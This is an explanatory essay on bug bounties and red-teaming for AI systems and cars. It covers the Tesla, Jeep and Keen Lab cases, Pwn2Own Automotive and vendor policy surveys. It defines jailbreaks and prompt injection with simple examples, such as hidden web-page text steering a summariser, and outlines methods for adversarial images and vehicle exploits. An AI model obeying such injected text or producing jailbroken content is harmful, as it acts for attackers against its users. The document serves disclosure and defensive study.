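# Bug bounties and trusted red-teaming for deployed AI systems, with the automotive cases

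## How bug bounties and red-teaming work, and why AI systems are a hard fit

A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for vulnerability reports that meet published rules. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system that an attacker can use to make it do something its owner forbids. Red-teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its weaknesses. Software companies developed both practices for ordinary code, and makers of AI products have adopted them, mostly since 2023.

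Bug bounties and red-teaming both build on a simpler arrangement, the vulnerability disclosure programme, which is a published channel for reporting vulnerabilities, with or without payment. These programmes usually ask for coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports privately and publishes only after the maker has had time to act. The delay matters because many reports concern a zero-day, a vulnerability the maker did not know about when someone showed or used it.

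### One report, from a car's nickname to a payment

The security researcher Sam Curry bought a Tesla Model 3 in early 2019 and spent a lot of time trying to make it do things it shouldn't. Curry's *Cracking my windshield and earning $10,000 on the Tesla Bug Bounty Program* describes one attempt. The car lets its owner give it a nickname, and the text field accepted very long entries, so in April Curry entered a piece of web code. This technique, called cross-site scripting, works when a website displays a user's text without neutralising it first, because the browser of anyone who opens the page then runs that text as a program. Curry's code would send back a message if this happened. No message came, and Curry forgot about it.

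In June a rock cracked Curry's windscreen, and he asked for a repair through Tesla's app. When a support agent opened the car's record on an internal dashboard, the code in the car's nickname ran and sent Curry a screenshot. It showed the car's speed, tyre pressure, software version and lock status, along with links which suggested that staff could send updates to cars from the same tool. The page's address contained a vehicle number from a running sequence, so an attacker could probably have looked up other people's cars by trying other numbers, though Curry did not try this.

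Curry submitted the report at 06:27 UTC on 20 June 2019. Tesla rated it P1, the top severity, and had a hot fix out by 20:35 the same day. Curry's timeline therefore shows a gap of about fourteen hours, although Curry's prose and Kovacs's news story in SecurityWeek both give twelve. Tesla paid $10,000 on 11 July, and Curry published the story.

Tesla's part began with triage, which meant checking, reproducing, ranking and de-duplicating incoming reports. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, gives current official advice on this stage in *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), written with the NSA and counterparts in Japan, the Netherlands and Britain. The agencies tell suppliers to acknowledge a report within a set time, such as two or three business days, and to keep it out of the customer-support queue, where staff may undervalue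 it or leak it by accident. Tesla seems to meet that pace. An undated snapshot of its page on the bounty platform Bugcrowd shows a decision on 75% of submissions within two days.

A flaw's severity rating sets the reward. Bugcrowd's public *Vulnerability Rating Taxonomy* gives each common kind of flaw a baseline rating, and Bugcrowd ties higher rewards to more severe security impact. The effort needed to find a flaw has little effect on the reward. Curry called the Tesla flaw "a very simple issue", yet it earned several times the $2,737.47 average payout that Tesla's page showed for a three-month period.

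The next step is to fix the flaw. After Tesla's patch, Curry tried the attack again and could not reproduce it. CISA and its partners recommend such a check as routine and also want developers to search their products for other flaws of the same class. Publication normally includes a CVE record, a standard public identifier for a specific vulnerability. *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell*, from CERT/CC, the coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, adds deployment as a last phase, because a patch protects nobody until it is installed. Tesla ran the dashboard itself, so it did not have to wait for anyone else to install the patch. According to CERT/CC, the process ends when the people involved have no work left and nobody else needs to be told.

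### Who may attack, and on what terms

Before any of this, a finder has to check the programme's scope, which lists the targets and kinds of finding it accepts or excludes. Tesla, for example, excludes attacks that alter road markings, and OpenAI has kept jailbreaks out of its ordinary security bounty. A finder also looks for safe harbour, a promise not to take legal action or close accounts over research that follows the stated rules.

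Owners who want outside help have five main designs to choose from. The terms below are typical ones, and individual programmes depart from them.

| Design | Who takes part | What access they get | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid disclosure channel | Anyone | The product as the public sees it | The finder, after a fix or an agreed delay |
| Public bounty | Anyone who accepts the rules | The public product, sometimes with test guides | The finder, once the owner has acted and if the rules allow |
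| Private bounty | Researchers the owner invites | Targets that outsiders may not even know about | Often only the owner, or the finder with the owner's consent |
| Timed contest | Registered entrants on fixed dates | The target the organiser supplies | The organiser decides, and the maker hears first |
| Contracted expert team | Specialists the owner has vetted | Whatever the contract grants, up to internal systems | Whoever the contract names |

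Fortune's *Tesla Offers Cybersecurity Experts a Bug-Hunting Reward* (2019) describes a timed contest, a format that later accompanied many bounties. Trend Micro's Pwn2Own competition in Vancouver added a car category that year, with a Tesla Model 3 as both the target and the prize. Tesla had run a standing bounty since 2014.

Trusted red-teaming is done by selected, vetted people, usually a contracted team, who get more access than the public under an agreement. Security professionals call the terms "rules of engagement". *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) treats these as mutual duties. The host defines the scope and the attackers it worries about, grants reasonable legal protection, and permits publication after a grace period. The team stays inside the bounds and reports what it finds through the agreed route.

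Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, collected the policies of 264 AI vendors. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of them, little more than a contact address at 8%, an unpaid programme with written rules at 16%, and a bounty at 40%. Ten vendors had private programmes, whose scope the researchers could not see.

Whenever only the owner may publish, outsiders have to take the owner's word for what the testers found and whether anyone fixed it. CISA and its partners advise suppliers against blanket non-disclosure agreements and "silent fixes", in which a supplier repairs a flaw without telling customers it existed. They are also wary of long embargoes, since an attacker may independently find the same flaw in the meantime.

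### Three ways to make a model misbehave

Curry's code snippet exploited a programmer's oversight. Attacks specific to AI target a machine-learning model, a program whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote.

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a model misreads it. For example, someone might change the brightness of a few hundred pixels in a photograph of a cat, too slightly for a person to notice, and cause an image classifier to label it a toaster. Attackers often don't have access to the internals of the model they are targeting, but they can develop the altered picture on their own model and then try it on the target. This is called a transfer attack.

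A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its safeguards should block. For example, a homework helper that must never swear might do so when a pupil asks for a play scene about a bad-tempered pirate. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works on most or all forbidden questions in a domain. Some developers defend against both with a classifier safeguard, a separate model that watches inputs or outputs and blocks forbidden content.

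Prompt injection means hiding instructions in material an AI system reads, so that the system acts for the attacker. For example, a user asks for a summary of a gardening web page whose author has written, in white text on a white background, that every summary must end by praising a certain brand of tea. The system follows the instruction and adds the praise. This is a nuisance in a chatbot but more serious in an agent, an AI system that acts through tools such as a browser, email or code, because the hidden text could cause it to send a message or delete a file.

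### Why a learned model strains the procedure

Tesla's developers presumably had a particular place to look, where the dashboard printed a nickname without cleaning it. Sinha and colleagues point out that common software vulnerabilities tend to come from isolated mistakes of this sort. A trained model has no such place. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers that training has adjusted together, and an odd response may go back to pieces of training data whose effect shows up only much later. Engineers can watch what goes in and what comes out, but often cannot explain why a given failure occurred. (Ordinary software can be opaque as well, as Sinha and colleagues concede, when its source code is closed or badly documented.)

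AI flaws are also hard to reproduce. Many language models choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can fail once and succeed a minute later. If a jailbreak works on one attempt in ten, a triage analyst who tries it five times has about a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of seeing it fail every time, and may reject a sound report. Confirming a fix is harder still. If attempts are independent, the analyst needs about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the success rate has dropped below 1%, and that covers only one wording of the prompt. Curry's single failed retry was decent evidence that Tesla had fixed the dashboard, but one failed retry would prove very little about a model. Piao and colleagues found five vendors, including Meta, that gave poor reproducibility as a reason for excluding AI reports.

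Vulnerabilities in AI systems are also hard to count. Someone who finds that the pirate play works can submit the same idea with a sailor, a football manager and a parrot, and it is unclear whether these are four vulnerabilities or one. In ordinary software, reports that the same patch would fix usually count as duplicates. Without a patch, triage staff have to guess whether reports share a cause inside a model nobody fully understands. If they divide reports too finely, they pay many times for one discovery, and if they group them too broadly, they reject something new. Sinha and colleagues propose borrowing a distinction from security practice, which has one catalogue for kinds of weakness (CWE) and another for particular instances (CVE). An unpatchable AI weakness would be a class, and each specific way of exploiting it would be a separate vulnerability. This would organize the records,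 but a company would still have to decide how much to pay for each variant.

Fixing a reported flaw in an AI model may not fully remove it. A developer can retrain the model on the reported prompt until that prompt stops working, but a similar phrasing may still work, or one that previously failed may start working. Researchers have studied adversarial examples on image classifiers for more than a decade, but Sinha and colleagues judge that they have made little progress on robustness. Companies cite this difficulty as a reason to exclude reports of such flaws. Google says of jailbreaks that "fully mitigating [it] may be completely infeasible", and OpenAI has argued that model flaws are not standalone vulnerabilities that anyone can fix directly. The company that receives the report may not even control the model, since many AI products run on another supplier's model. Once a developer has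 released a model's weights for download, it cannot recall the copies.

Software also has flaws that can't be patched. Sinha and colleagues mention Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors, and the Border Gateway Protocol, the insecure system that networks use to share routes for internet traffic. The industry blocks the specific attacks it knows about, makes new ones harder to carry out and puts further defences around the weak part. The difference between software and AI models is therefore one of degree, though flaws without a clean fix are the exception in software and seem to be the norm in models.

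The hardest question may be what counts as harm. CERT/CC defines vulnerabilities as conditions or behaviours that allow "the violation of an explicit or implicit security policy". Strangers clearly should not have been able to see the speed of Curry's car, but when a homework helper swears, somebody has to decide whether the company promised parents clean language and whether swearing as a pirate counts. Piao and colleagues compare AI products with spell-checkers, which nobody expects to refuse to correct the grammar of abusive text. The expectation that an AI product should prevent harm is new, and vendors disagree about how far it extends.

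Only 48 of the 264 vendors mentioned AI flaws. All nine policies that mentioned unauthorised data access accepted it. Ten mentions of prompt injection put it in scope and four put it out. For jailbreaks, the split was three in and eight out, and for hallucination, the production of false statements, it was one in and six out. Harmful or insecure output had ten in scope and twelve out. Vendors accept an AI flaw much more readily when it breaks something they already protected than when the damage consists of the words themselves. The most common stated objections were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact, from eight vendors, and that the system was behaving as expected, from seven.

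These numbers are small and describe only written policies. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, patched a prompt injection that let an attacker run code, even though its policy didn't mention AI vulnerabilities. Bugcrowd grades prompt injection P1 in its standard taxonomy, the same grade Tesla gave Curry's report, though its customers may adjust the ratings. Still, only 5% of vendors treated discrimination, toxicity and misinformation issues as reportable vulnerabilities, although such issues made up 41% of the public AI incidents that Piao and colleagues examined.

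Piao and colleagues found 33 bounties with public reward information for AI vulnerabilities. Most of them (20) used the same reward bands as for other vulnerabilities, nine paid more than for most traditional flaws of similar severity, and four paid less. None paid more for an AI flaw than for the most severe traditional flaws.

### The proposals of 2018 and 2020

Brundage, Avin and colleagues raised several of these problems in 2018, before most companies had a policy to test. Their report, *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, has a short passage on "AI-specific exploit bounties" in an appendix of research questions. They asked whether existing bounties would extend to AI, whether vendors should offer special ones, and whether a government or charity might pay where no vendor would, for instance for flaws in open-source machine-learning frameworks.

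The 2018 report left open several related questions that are still relevant: what the equivalent of "patching" is for an AI system, whether red-teaming can catch most serious vulnerabilities or there is too much to attack, and whether people should presume AI systems vulnerable until proven secure. If they should, privately disclosing another flaw might be unnecessary, because the maker should already assume such flaws exist.

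Two years later, a larger group that included many of the same people recommended that developers pilot "bias and safety bounties" (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020, *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*). They argued that outsiders had too little incentive, and no formal process, to look for such problems. Journalists and civil society groups had been doing much of the work, and consumers who noticed something wrong reported it on social media or to the press. A bounty would give these people a direct way to report problems to the developer and a reason to do so early.

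They wrote that the analogy with security bugs was imperfect, and that a bounty program would have to set rates for different severities, design ways to report a problem from inside a deployed product, and avoid rewarding the wrong kind of work. The pool of bounty hunters might also be too small to give much assurance.

Their most useful point is that a developer might pay for information even without a ready fix, because accurate documentation is valuable to users in itself and because "there is often no pretense of AI systems being fully robust". This conflicts with the reasoning OpenAI later gave for exclusion. Paying for reports of flaws nobody can repair makes little sense if a bounty is meant to produce repairs, but a developer that knows about such a flaw can still warn customers, keep the model away from a risky task or put a filter in front of it. Paying for knowledge therefore seems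 the better approach for AI, although reports of things the developer cannot fix could keep arriving indefinitely. The 2020 report allowed for some variation, and recommended more care where the affected model is already in widely used products.

### Whether AI red-teaming is a branch of cyber red-teaming

Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, argue that AI red-teaming is a specialised form of cyber red-teaming, and that the two communities should merge their methods rather than rely on separate institutions.

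A deployed chatbot or self-driving car consists of one or more models inside many layers of ordinary software, and an attacker targets whichever part is weakest. A red team is meant to imitate a real adversary, so it fails at its purpose if it tests only the model or only the software around it. To argue that existing practice falls well short of this, Sinha and colleagues rely on a systematic review of 99 papers on AI red-teaming and 69 on cyber red-teaming. None of the cyber papers described a team exploiting an AI component, and none of the AI papers reported scanning a system or exploiting its conventional software.

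*From Firewalls to Frontiers*, by Sinha and colleagues, is most critical of jailbreak research. It repeats the criticism that such work often leaves the imagined attacker vague, chases small gains in success rate, and ignores whether the same content was available through a web search. Cybersecurity teams begin by asking who would attack, with what resources and for what purpose. They also have habits of disclosure that AI researchers and companies lack. For example, researchers told OpenAI about a method for extracting a model's training data, and OpenAI patched the vulnerability, but Google later released models that had it too. The paper suggests that better coordination might have prevented this.

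Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee argue in *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* that machine-learning models pose unique challenges and need a specialised process, which they call coordinated flaw disclosure. Sceptics of a merger with cybersecurity also worry that it would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. Sinha and colleagues reply that attackers do not separate AI problems from software problems, and that security teams have already adapted to the internet, cloud services and connected devices.

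The reply is strong where there is an attacker but weaker for harms that need no attack, such as a hiring model that marks down women or a chatbot that invents a court case. Sinha and colleagues partly concede this when they advise security teams to bring in psychologists, sociologists, chemists or virologists for risks the teams do not understand. Their position looks largely right for adversarial failures, but after a merger the cyber teams would still have to work out how to handle a valid report of a serious flaw that cannot be fixed.

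Companies have not settled how to handle AI vulnerabilities either. Piao and colleagues found 29 vendors, including Amazon, Apple and Nvidia, that handle them under their existing rules. Google runs a separate programme for abuse risks. Eight others, including OpenAI and GitHub at the time of the study, sent AI issues to a separate channel that paid nothing.

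## Car makers' programmes, from the 2015 Jeep recall to Pwn2Own Automotive

Car makers had to decide how to treat outsiders' reports some years before AI companies did, and an attack on a Jeep did much to force the decision. In July 2015 *Wired* described how two security researchers, Charlie Miller and Chris Valasek, wirelessly took over a Jeep Cherokee as it was being driven. According to Scientific American's *Hack Attack on Car Controls Is a Credible Threat*, they cut the transmission and later disabled the brakes, and the Jeep ended up in a ditch beside the highway.

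A modern car contains many computers, called electronic control units, that run systems such as the brakes, steering and locks. They exchange messages over a shared network called the CAN bus. In 2010, academic researchers showed that anyone who could send messages on this network could interfere with the brakes. Critics answered that such an attacker would have to be inside the car and could just as well cut a cable. A year later the researchers broke into a car remotely, but they did not publish which car they had used or how the attack worked.

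Miller and Valasek met the same objection after attacking a Ford and a Toyota, and they set out to answer it. In *Remote Exploitation of an Unaltered Passenger Vehicle*, Valasek and Miller (2015) explain that they chose the 2014 Jeep because it had many ways in and a simple internal layout. It also had features such as automatic parking, which let a computer turn the steering wheel, and it fitted their budget.

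### From the phone network to the brakes

The attack came through the radio, a touchscreen unit with its own mobile data connection from the carrier Sprint. A service meant only for communication between the radio's own programs was open to the network. It required no password, and one of its functions was designed to run any command it received.

At first the pair reached this service through the car's Wi-Fi hotspot, which had a range of about 32 metres and worked only if the owner paid for it. They then bought a miniature phone mast because they assumed Sprint would block traffic between two devices on its ordinary network. Sprint didn't, so any Sprint device in the country could contact any other, and Valasek connected from Pittsburgh to the Jeep in St Louis.

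The radio's main chip could not send messages to the control network, but the researchers found a way to use it to load altered software onto a second chip in the same unit that could. They could then send messages to the locks, the indicators and the rev counter. Commands to disable the brakes or turn the wheel were more dangerous, but they relied on diagnostic messages meant for mechanics, which most control units ignore above 5 to 10 miles per hour. The Jeep's brake unit also had a sensible defence. It switched off collision prevention when it received contradictory messages, instead of acting on the attacker's messages.

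Valasek and Miller estimated how many cars were exposed by scanning Sprint's network and applying a method that ecologists use to count animals. The fewer tagged animals from a first catch that reappear in a second, the larger the estimated population. One session found 2,695 cars, with 21 repeats. Their formula (2,694² ÷ 19) gave about 382,000 vulnerable vehicles, with a range of 292,000 to 471,000. They admitted that their scan did not quite meet the method's assumptions, and the recall covered more than three times their estimate.

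### A fix sent by post

Miller and Valasek told Fiat Chrysler, Jeep's owner, about the open service in October 2014. In March 2015 they told the company that they could also reprogram the second chip and would present the work at two conferences in August. In May they reported that the attack worked over the mobile network, so an attacker could be anywhere in the country. Fiat Chrysler released a patch on 16 July, nine months after the first report and about two months after the May report. *Wired* published its article five days later.

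The patch made the radio refuse incoming network connections, but Fiat Chrysler could not send it to the cars over the air, so owners had to download it to a USB stick or visit a dealer. On 23 July the company filed a recall, under which it would post a USB stick to every owner. The recall covers 1,416,903 vehicles, according to the latest version of the company's filing held by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator (*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 15V-461*, 2017). Fiat Chrysler did not concede that the cars had a defect in the legal sense. It also wrote that exploiting the flaw had required "physical access to a subject vehicle". This can only be true of preparing the attack, since the finished attack needed no contact with the target car.

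Sprint fixed the worst of the problem much faster by closing the port that the attack used, on 22 July by Fiat Chrysler's account and on 24 July by Valasek and Miller's. This ended long-range attacks on every affected car at once, without owners having to do anything. An attacker now had to be near the car. Fiat Chrysler estimated that the remaining Wi-Fi risk applied to about 3% of owners, those who paid for the hotspot. Valasek and Miller noted that an attack through a miniature phone mast near the car would also still work.

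The cars themselves took far longer. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 15V-461* (2017) allows a calculation of how many had received the remedy:

| Reporting period | Vehicles remedied | Share of the recall |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2015 | 537,305 | 38% |
| Fourth quarter of 2015 | 967,732 | 68% |
| Second quarter of 2016 | 1,134,759 | 80% |
| First quarter of 2017 | 1,397,612 | 99% |

Almost a year after the patch came out, about 280,000 vehicles still lacked it. If Sprint had not blocked the port, all of them would have remained open to attack from across the country.

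According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2015), the regulator opened a query on 24 July into whether the repair worked, whether the cars had other security flaws and whether the radio's manufacturer had supplied similar units for other vehicles. Bounty programmes rarely have anyone to make such checks. Fiat Chrysler's successor, Stellantis, can now repair radios remotely. Shepardson of Reuters reported in *Stellantis recalls 955,000 vehicles because radio software may disrupt rear-view camera* that owners in the August 2026 recall, which was not over a security flaw, were to get the new radio software over the air.

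### Fiat Chrysler pays a little, General Motors pays nothing

General Motors opened a disclosure programme in January 2016 on HackerOne, a platform that connects companies with outside researchers. SecurityWeek's *General Motors Launches Vulnerability Disclosure Program* noted at the time that it offered no rewards. Fiat Chrysler followed in July with a public bounty on Bugcrowd. Its American arm, FCA US (2016), announced payments of $150 to $1,500, depending on how critical the flaw was and how many users it affected. In the same announcement, the company complained about people who publicise vulnerabilities "for the singular purpose of grabbing headlines or fame".

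Those sums were small for the amount of work behind the Jeep attack, which Valasek and Miller called the culmination of three years of research. A specialist would not have taken on such a project for $1,500. A bounty at that level could attract people who happened to notice a flaw or who enjoyed tinkering with their cars, which is roughly how Fiat Chrysler's security manager described the likely participants. The maximum has since risen, and an undated page for Stellantis lists rewards of $150 to $7,500.

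By March 2018 more than 500 researchers had found over 700 vulnerabilities through GM's unpaid channel, according to Gizmodo's *General Motors Is Expanding Its Bug Bounty Program*. One researcher found a way round the data limits on GM's in-car Wi-Fi, and GM fixed the flaw within days through its telecoms partner, without touching a vehicle. GM's security chief said the company probably would not have tested for it. The total does not show how many of the flaws were serious, and the programme covered websites and dealerships as well as cars.

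Access was a bigger obstacle than money for researchers who wanted to study vehicles. They could download an app for free but had to buy a car. GM therefore planned a private bounty for the summer of 2018 and proposed to bring selected researchers to its headquarters to work directly on its touchscreen units. It chose those units because attackers often get in through them and because they run Linux and Android, which many security researchers already know.

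General Motors' policy for its public programme, *Committed to Security Coordination*, still mentions no reward in a version dated October 2025. It forbids finders to publish a flaw before GM confirms a fix, even when no date has been set for completing it. This is strict but workable for ordinary software. But nobody knows how to repair many flaws in AI models, and the same clause would bar finders from ever publishing them.

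### Tesla's ten days

In September 2016 Keen Security Lab, a research team at the Chinese company Tencent, hacked a Tesla Model S by a route much like the one into the Jeep. Teslas automatically rejoined the Wi-Fi network offered at Tesla service centres and charging stations. *Free-Fall*, by Nie, Liu and Du, describes how a fake hotspot with the same name could send the car's web browser to a page the researchers controlled.

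The Tesla's browser and operating system were both old and had many vulnerabilities. Two of the flaws the team exploited had CVE numbers from 2011 and 2013, so they were public knowledge well before anyone used them against a Tesla.

The team moved from the touchscreen computer to the gateway, a separate unit that passes messages between the touchscreen and the control network. The gateway accepted new software if it had the right checksum, a number computed from a file to reveal accidental damage. Anyone who alters a file can compute a new checksum, so the team was able to install its own version of the software. It could then send messages to the car's control units while the car was moving. The team could open the boot at speed or, at low speed, disable the stability-control unit, which left the driver without power-assisted steering or brakes.

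Tesla sent out an update ten days after receiving the report. It patched the flaws and added code signing, which gives each piece of software a cryptographic signature that only the holder of a secret key can produce. The gateway now checked the signature on the update program, which in turn checked the signature on the software for each control unit. Patching the browser would have blocked this team's way in, but code signing also stops attackers who reach the gateway another way from installing their own software just by recomputing a checksum.

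Comparing Tesla's ten days with the Jeep's nine months is a bit unfair to Fiat Chrysler, since Miller and Valasek delivered their findings piecemeal. Even measured from May 2015, when the company learned about the mobile route, the patch took two months. Unlike Tesla, Fiat Chrysler then had to wait for people to plug in USB sticks.

### What Tesla pays for

Tesla dates its bug bounty to 2014. According to Teslarati's *Tesla extends 'bug bounty' to energy products, increases payout by 50%*, the programme initially covered only the company's website, in 2015, and paid $25 to $1,000 per flaw. Later that year, SecurityWeek reported that the programme paid up to $10,000 and now also covered mobile apps and hardware, including the cars. By then, two researchers had taken full control of a Model S touchscreen, starting with physical access to the car.

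In September 2018 Tesla introduced "research-registered vehicles" (Bisson 2018). An owner applies to become a pre-approved researcher and registers a particular car. If the research breaks the car's software, Tesla will make reasonable efforts to restore it, remotely or at a service centre, but it limits how many times it will do so and does not cover towing. These terms, and the legal promises that come with them, make it less risky for people to experiment on cars they already own, which is a different approach to the problem of access from GM's.

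Soon afterwards Tesla raised its maximum reward for vehicle flaws to $15,000. A saved copy of its Bugcrowd page from this period shows 510 rewarded vulnerabilities. The page lists rewards for web flaws by type, including $100 to $1,000 for cross-site scripting. Tesla paid Curry ten times the top of that range for the car-nickname flaw, presumably because it reached a staff dashboard connected to customers' cars.

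A later schedule, in Bugcrowd's *NEW REWARDS section on the brief*, sets vehicle rewards by how far into the car an attacker gets and how much help the attacker needs:

| Severity | Reward | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | $50,000–$100,000 | Running code on a control computer such as Autopilot or the gateway; taking full control of the touchscreen remotely with no action by the driver |
| High | $20,000–$50,000 | Taking full control of the touchscreen remotely after one click by the driver; keeping full control after a restart |
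| Moderate | $10,000–$20,000 | Running code remotely on the touchscreen with limited privileges; taking full control through a USB or network cable |
| Low | $500–$10,000 | Getting past the PIN that a driver must enter before setting off |

The schedule is undated, but Tesla probably published it between December 2022 and 26 April 2024. It offers a reward for breaking out of the virtual machine that runs Steam, a games service Tesla brought to its cars in December 2022. Bugcrowd's *Program updates for Tesla* announced the earlier rise to $15,000, but a copy stored on 26 April 2024 has the $100,000 ceiling in its page header. The copy with the $15,000 ceiling looks outdated, and the *Tesla* entry in an independent directory of bounties still gave $100,000 in May 2026.

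The Jeep and Keen Lab attacks, which embarrassed the industry, would both fit Tesla's highest bounty band, since each went from a touchscreen unit to the control network.

In an August 2026 copy of its *Product Security* page, Tesla keeps the registration scheme and asks researchers to report within seven days any flaw that reaches beyond their own registered car. The page has three conditions that the older Bugcrowd copy lacks. Researchers may alter only vehicles they own or have permission to use, they must not create unsafe conditions, and they may test only the "security mechanisms" of the touchscreen, the gateway, Tesla's own control units and its energy products. The Autopilot computer is presumably one of those control units, but its trained model's ability to recognise a lorry is not obviously a security mechanism.

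### Pwn2Own Automotive

Contests have offered larger rewards than standing bounty programmes. At Pwn2Own in 2019, the organisers offered $250,000 for running code on a Tesla's gateway, its Autopilot computer or the unit that handles its alarm, as InsideEVs' *Can you hack it?* reported. Tesla's own programme then paid at most $15,000. A contest can offer more because it runs for a few days and pays for a small number of successes, whereas a standing programme has to pay everyone who qualifies.

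Zero Day Initiative's *(Pwn2Own) Tesla Model 3 VCSEC Integer Overflow Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) describes an attack that eventually compromised the alarm unit. By forging a reply from the tyre-pressure sensors, a nearby attacker could run code on the unit and send any message to the control network. The organisers told Tesla on 28 March 2024, Tesla fixed the flaw in firmware version 2024.14, and the public advisory appeared in April 2025.

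In January 2024 the same organisers, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, launched a separate contest for cars in Tokyo, with Tesla as a partner. They promised more than $1 million in cash and prizes and a focus on a vehicle's separate components (Zero Day Initiative, *Revealing the Targets and Rules for the First Pwn2Own Automotive*). The four categories were Teslas, touchscreen units, electric car chargers and operating systems. The first contest paid $1,323,750 for 49 zero-days. The 2025 contest paid $886,250 for another 49 (Childs, 2025, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2025*), and the 2026 contest paid $1,047,000 for 76 (Childs, 2026, *Pwn2Own Automotive 2026*).

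The average payment per zero-day therefore fell from about $27,000 to $18,000 and then to $14,000. These averages are rough, partly because the totals include payments for "collisions", in which a contestant succeeds with a flaw that someone else has already found. On the last day of the contest, three of the ten successful entries involved a collision in 2025, and seven of thirteen did in 2026.

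Frequent repeats suggest that contestants are using up the easily found flaws in a given device, by the same logic that Valasek and Miller used to count Jeeps. But late entries are bound to include more repeats, and new devices keep arriving. Contestants hacked Alpine, Kenwood, Sony and Autel products on the final day in both years. The contest seems good at getting particular flaws reported to device makers, but there is little sign that it has made the next model much harder to break.

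The contest also has almost nothing to do with how a car perceives the road. In the first edition, an entry had to change the normal course of a program so that it carried out "arbitrary instructions", according to *Tesla Secures Title Sponsorship for Pwn2Own Automotive Event*, by VicOne, the Trend Micro subsidiary that co-hosts the contest. A doctored road sign would fail that test, because it changes what a vision model concludes but leaves every program in the car running as its developers wrote it. All 23 entries on the final days of the 2025 and 2026 contests attacked touchscreen units or chargers. If a similar rule applied in those years, an attack on a perception model is very unlikely to have been entered on the earlier days either.

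### What regulators require

For many manufacturers, handling vulnerabilities is now a legal duty. UN Regulation No. 155, adopted in 2020, applies in the European Union, Japan and other places that follow the UN's vehicle rules, but not in the United States. A manufacturer needs a certified system for managing cybersecurity to get a new type of vehicle approved. It must continually monitor for attacks, threats and vulnerabilities, including in cars already on the road, and deal within a "reasonable" time with those that need a response. At least once a year, it must report its monitoring results to the approval authority, which can withdraw the certificate if the manufacturer's response is inadequate.

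ISO/SAE 21434, an international engineering standard from 2021, describes the work in more detail, and manufacturers commonly use it to show that they meet the regulation. The standard requires a company to gather security information from internal and external sources, decide which of it matters, analyse weaknesses to see whether an attacker could exploit them, and track each vulnerability until someone has dealt with the risk. The company also needs a plan for responding to incidents and must tell customers when security support for a product ends.

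Neither document requires a manufacturer to pay finders. A company could comply by running an unpaid channel like GM's or by relying mostly on its own staff and suppliers. Under the regulation, an authority can ask what happened to a problem after the company learned of it, much as NHTSA did with the Jeep, whereas bounty rules alone don't give finders that backing.

### Why these reports were easy to act on

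The car programmes worked best where a fault was reproducible. The Jeep's radio accepted unauthorised commands every time, as did other cars with the same software. General Motors asks for enough detail to repeat the attack, and Stellantis promises payment only for "reproducible and legitimate vulnerabilities". Bugcrowd tells researchers that Tesla may pay less if an attack is unreliable or depends on unusual conditions. Paying less for unreliable attacks is fair for ordinary software, but it would undervalue an attack on a vision model that succeeds one time in five, because failing that often at a junction is dangerous.

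Remote repair made vulnerability reports more useful. When a company can change its cars within days, someone who finds a flaw has good reason to keep it private briefly, and early notice prevents attacks. The remote fix doesn't have to be made inside the car, as Sprint's blocked port and GM's Wi-Fi repair showed. In each case, though, somebody knew exactly which connection to close or which line of code to change.

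Severity was comparatively easy to agree on as well. Tesla can rank a flaw by asking whether the attacker was far away, whether the driver had to do anything and whether the attacker's code reached the control network. Tesla and the researcher can both check the answers, so the researcher can estimate the reward before starting and has grounds to argue if the offer is low. But all three questions assume that the attacker runs code somewhere. Someone who misleads Autopilot with paint runs no code, and Tesla's reward schedule has no row for the result, even if the car changes lanes into traffic.

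## Stickers on the road: attacks on car vision that earned no bounty

In March 2019 Keen Security Lab, the Tencent team that had broken into a Tesla through a fake hotspot in 2016, published *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot*. The team took over the Autopilot computer of a Model S and steered the car with a gamepad. The team also switched on the wipers with a picture and led the car into the oncoming lane with stickers on the road. Tesla had patched the flaw behind the gamepad attack, but it did not accept that the other two findings were security problems.

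### How Keen found the pictures

Autopilot is a driver-assistance system that can steer, keep its distance and change lanes, but the driver has to stay ready to take over. The test car was a Model S 75 running software from early 2018. Keen's researchers had used a software flaw to gain root access (complete administrative control) to its Autopilot computer. This let them replace a camera image with one of their own just before it reached the neural network, and then read the network's output. They needed this access only to develop their attacks. The wiper and lane attacks work on a car whose computer has not been hacked.

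Cars traditionally detect rain with an optical sensor. Tesla instead used a wide-angle camera and a neural network that scores from 0 to 1 how likely the windscreen is to be wet. The wipers start when the score is high enough. Keen could not follow the network's calculations, so it had to search by trial and error. Each trial on the car took at least a second, which ruled out the standard methods because they need enormous numbers of trials.

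The researchers instead started with 50 random patterns of noise, added each to a picture of a dry windscreen and scored the results on the car. They then shifted each pattern partly towards its own best version so far and partly towards the best version of any of the 50, and repeated the process. The score rose from 0.0113 to 0.8204, although a person could hardly tell the two pictures apart. When they fed the altered picture to the computer, the wipers started moving very fast.

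An attacker in the physical world can't alter every pixel of a camera's image, so Keen tested a physical attack by putting a television in front of the car and using the car itself to score the images on the screen. Scattered black and white dots hardly raised the score, probably because the camera's resolution was too low to capture them. A texture resembling water or stone worked as well as splashing the glass. Keen suggested that an attacker could put such a screen by the roadside or in the back window of a taxi.

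For the lane attack, Keen first tried to hide a real lane line from the car. It succeeded only with patches so conspicuous that a driver would probably notice them. Keen concluded that Tesla's lane recognition was robust, and guessed that Tesla had trained it on many broken and half-covered lines. Keen then tested whether a network so good at finding faint lines would also detect lines that did not exist. It placed three small stickers at a junction, and the car, steering itself, followed them as a continuation of its lane to the wrong side of the road. Keen gave no success rate, so it is hard to judge how reliable the attack was.

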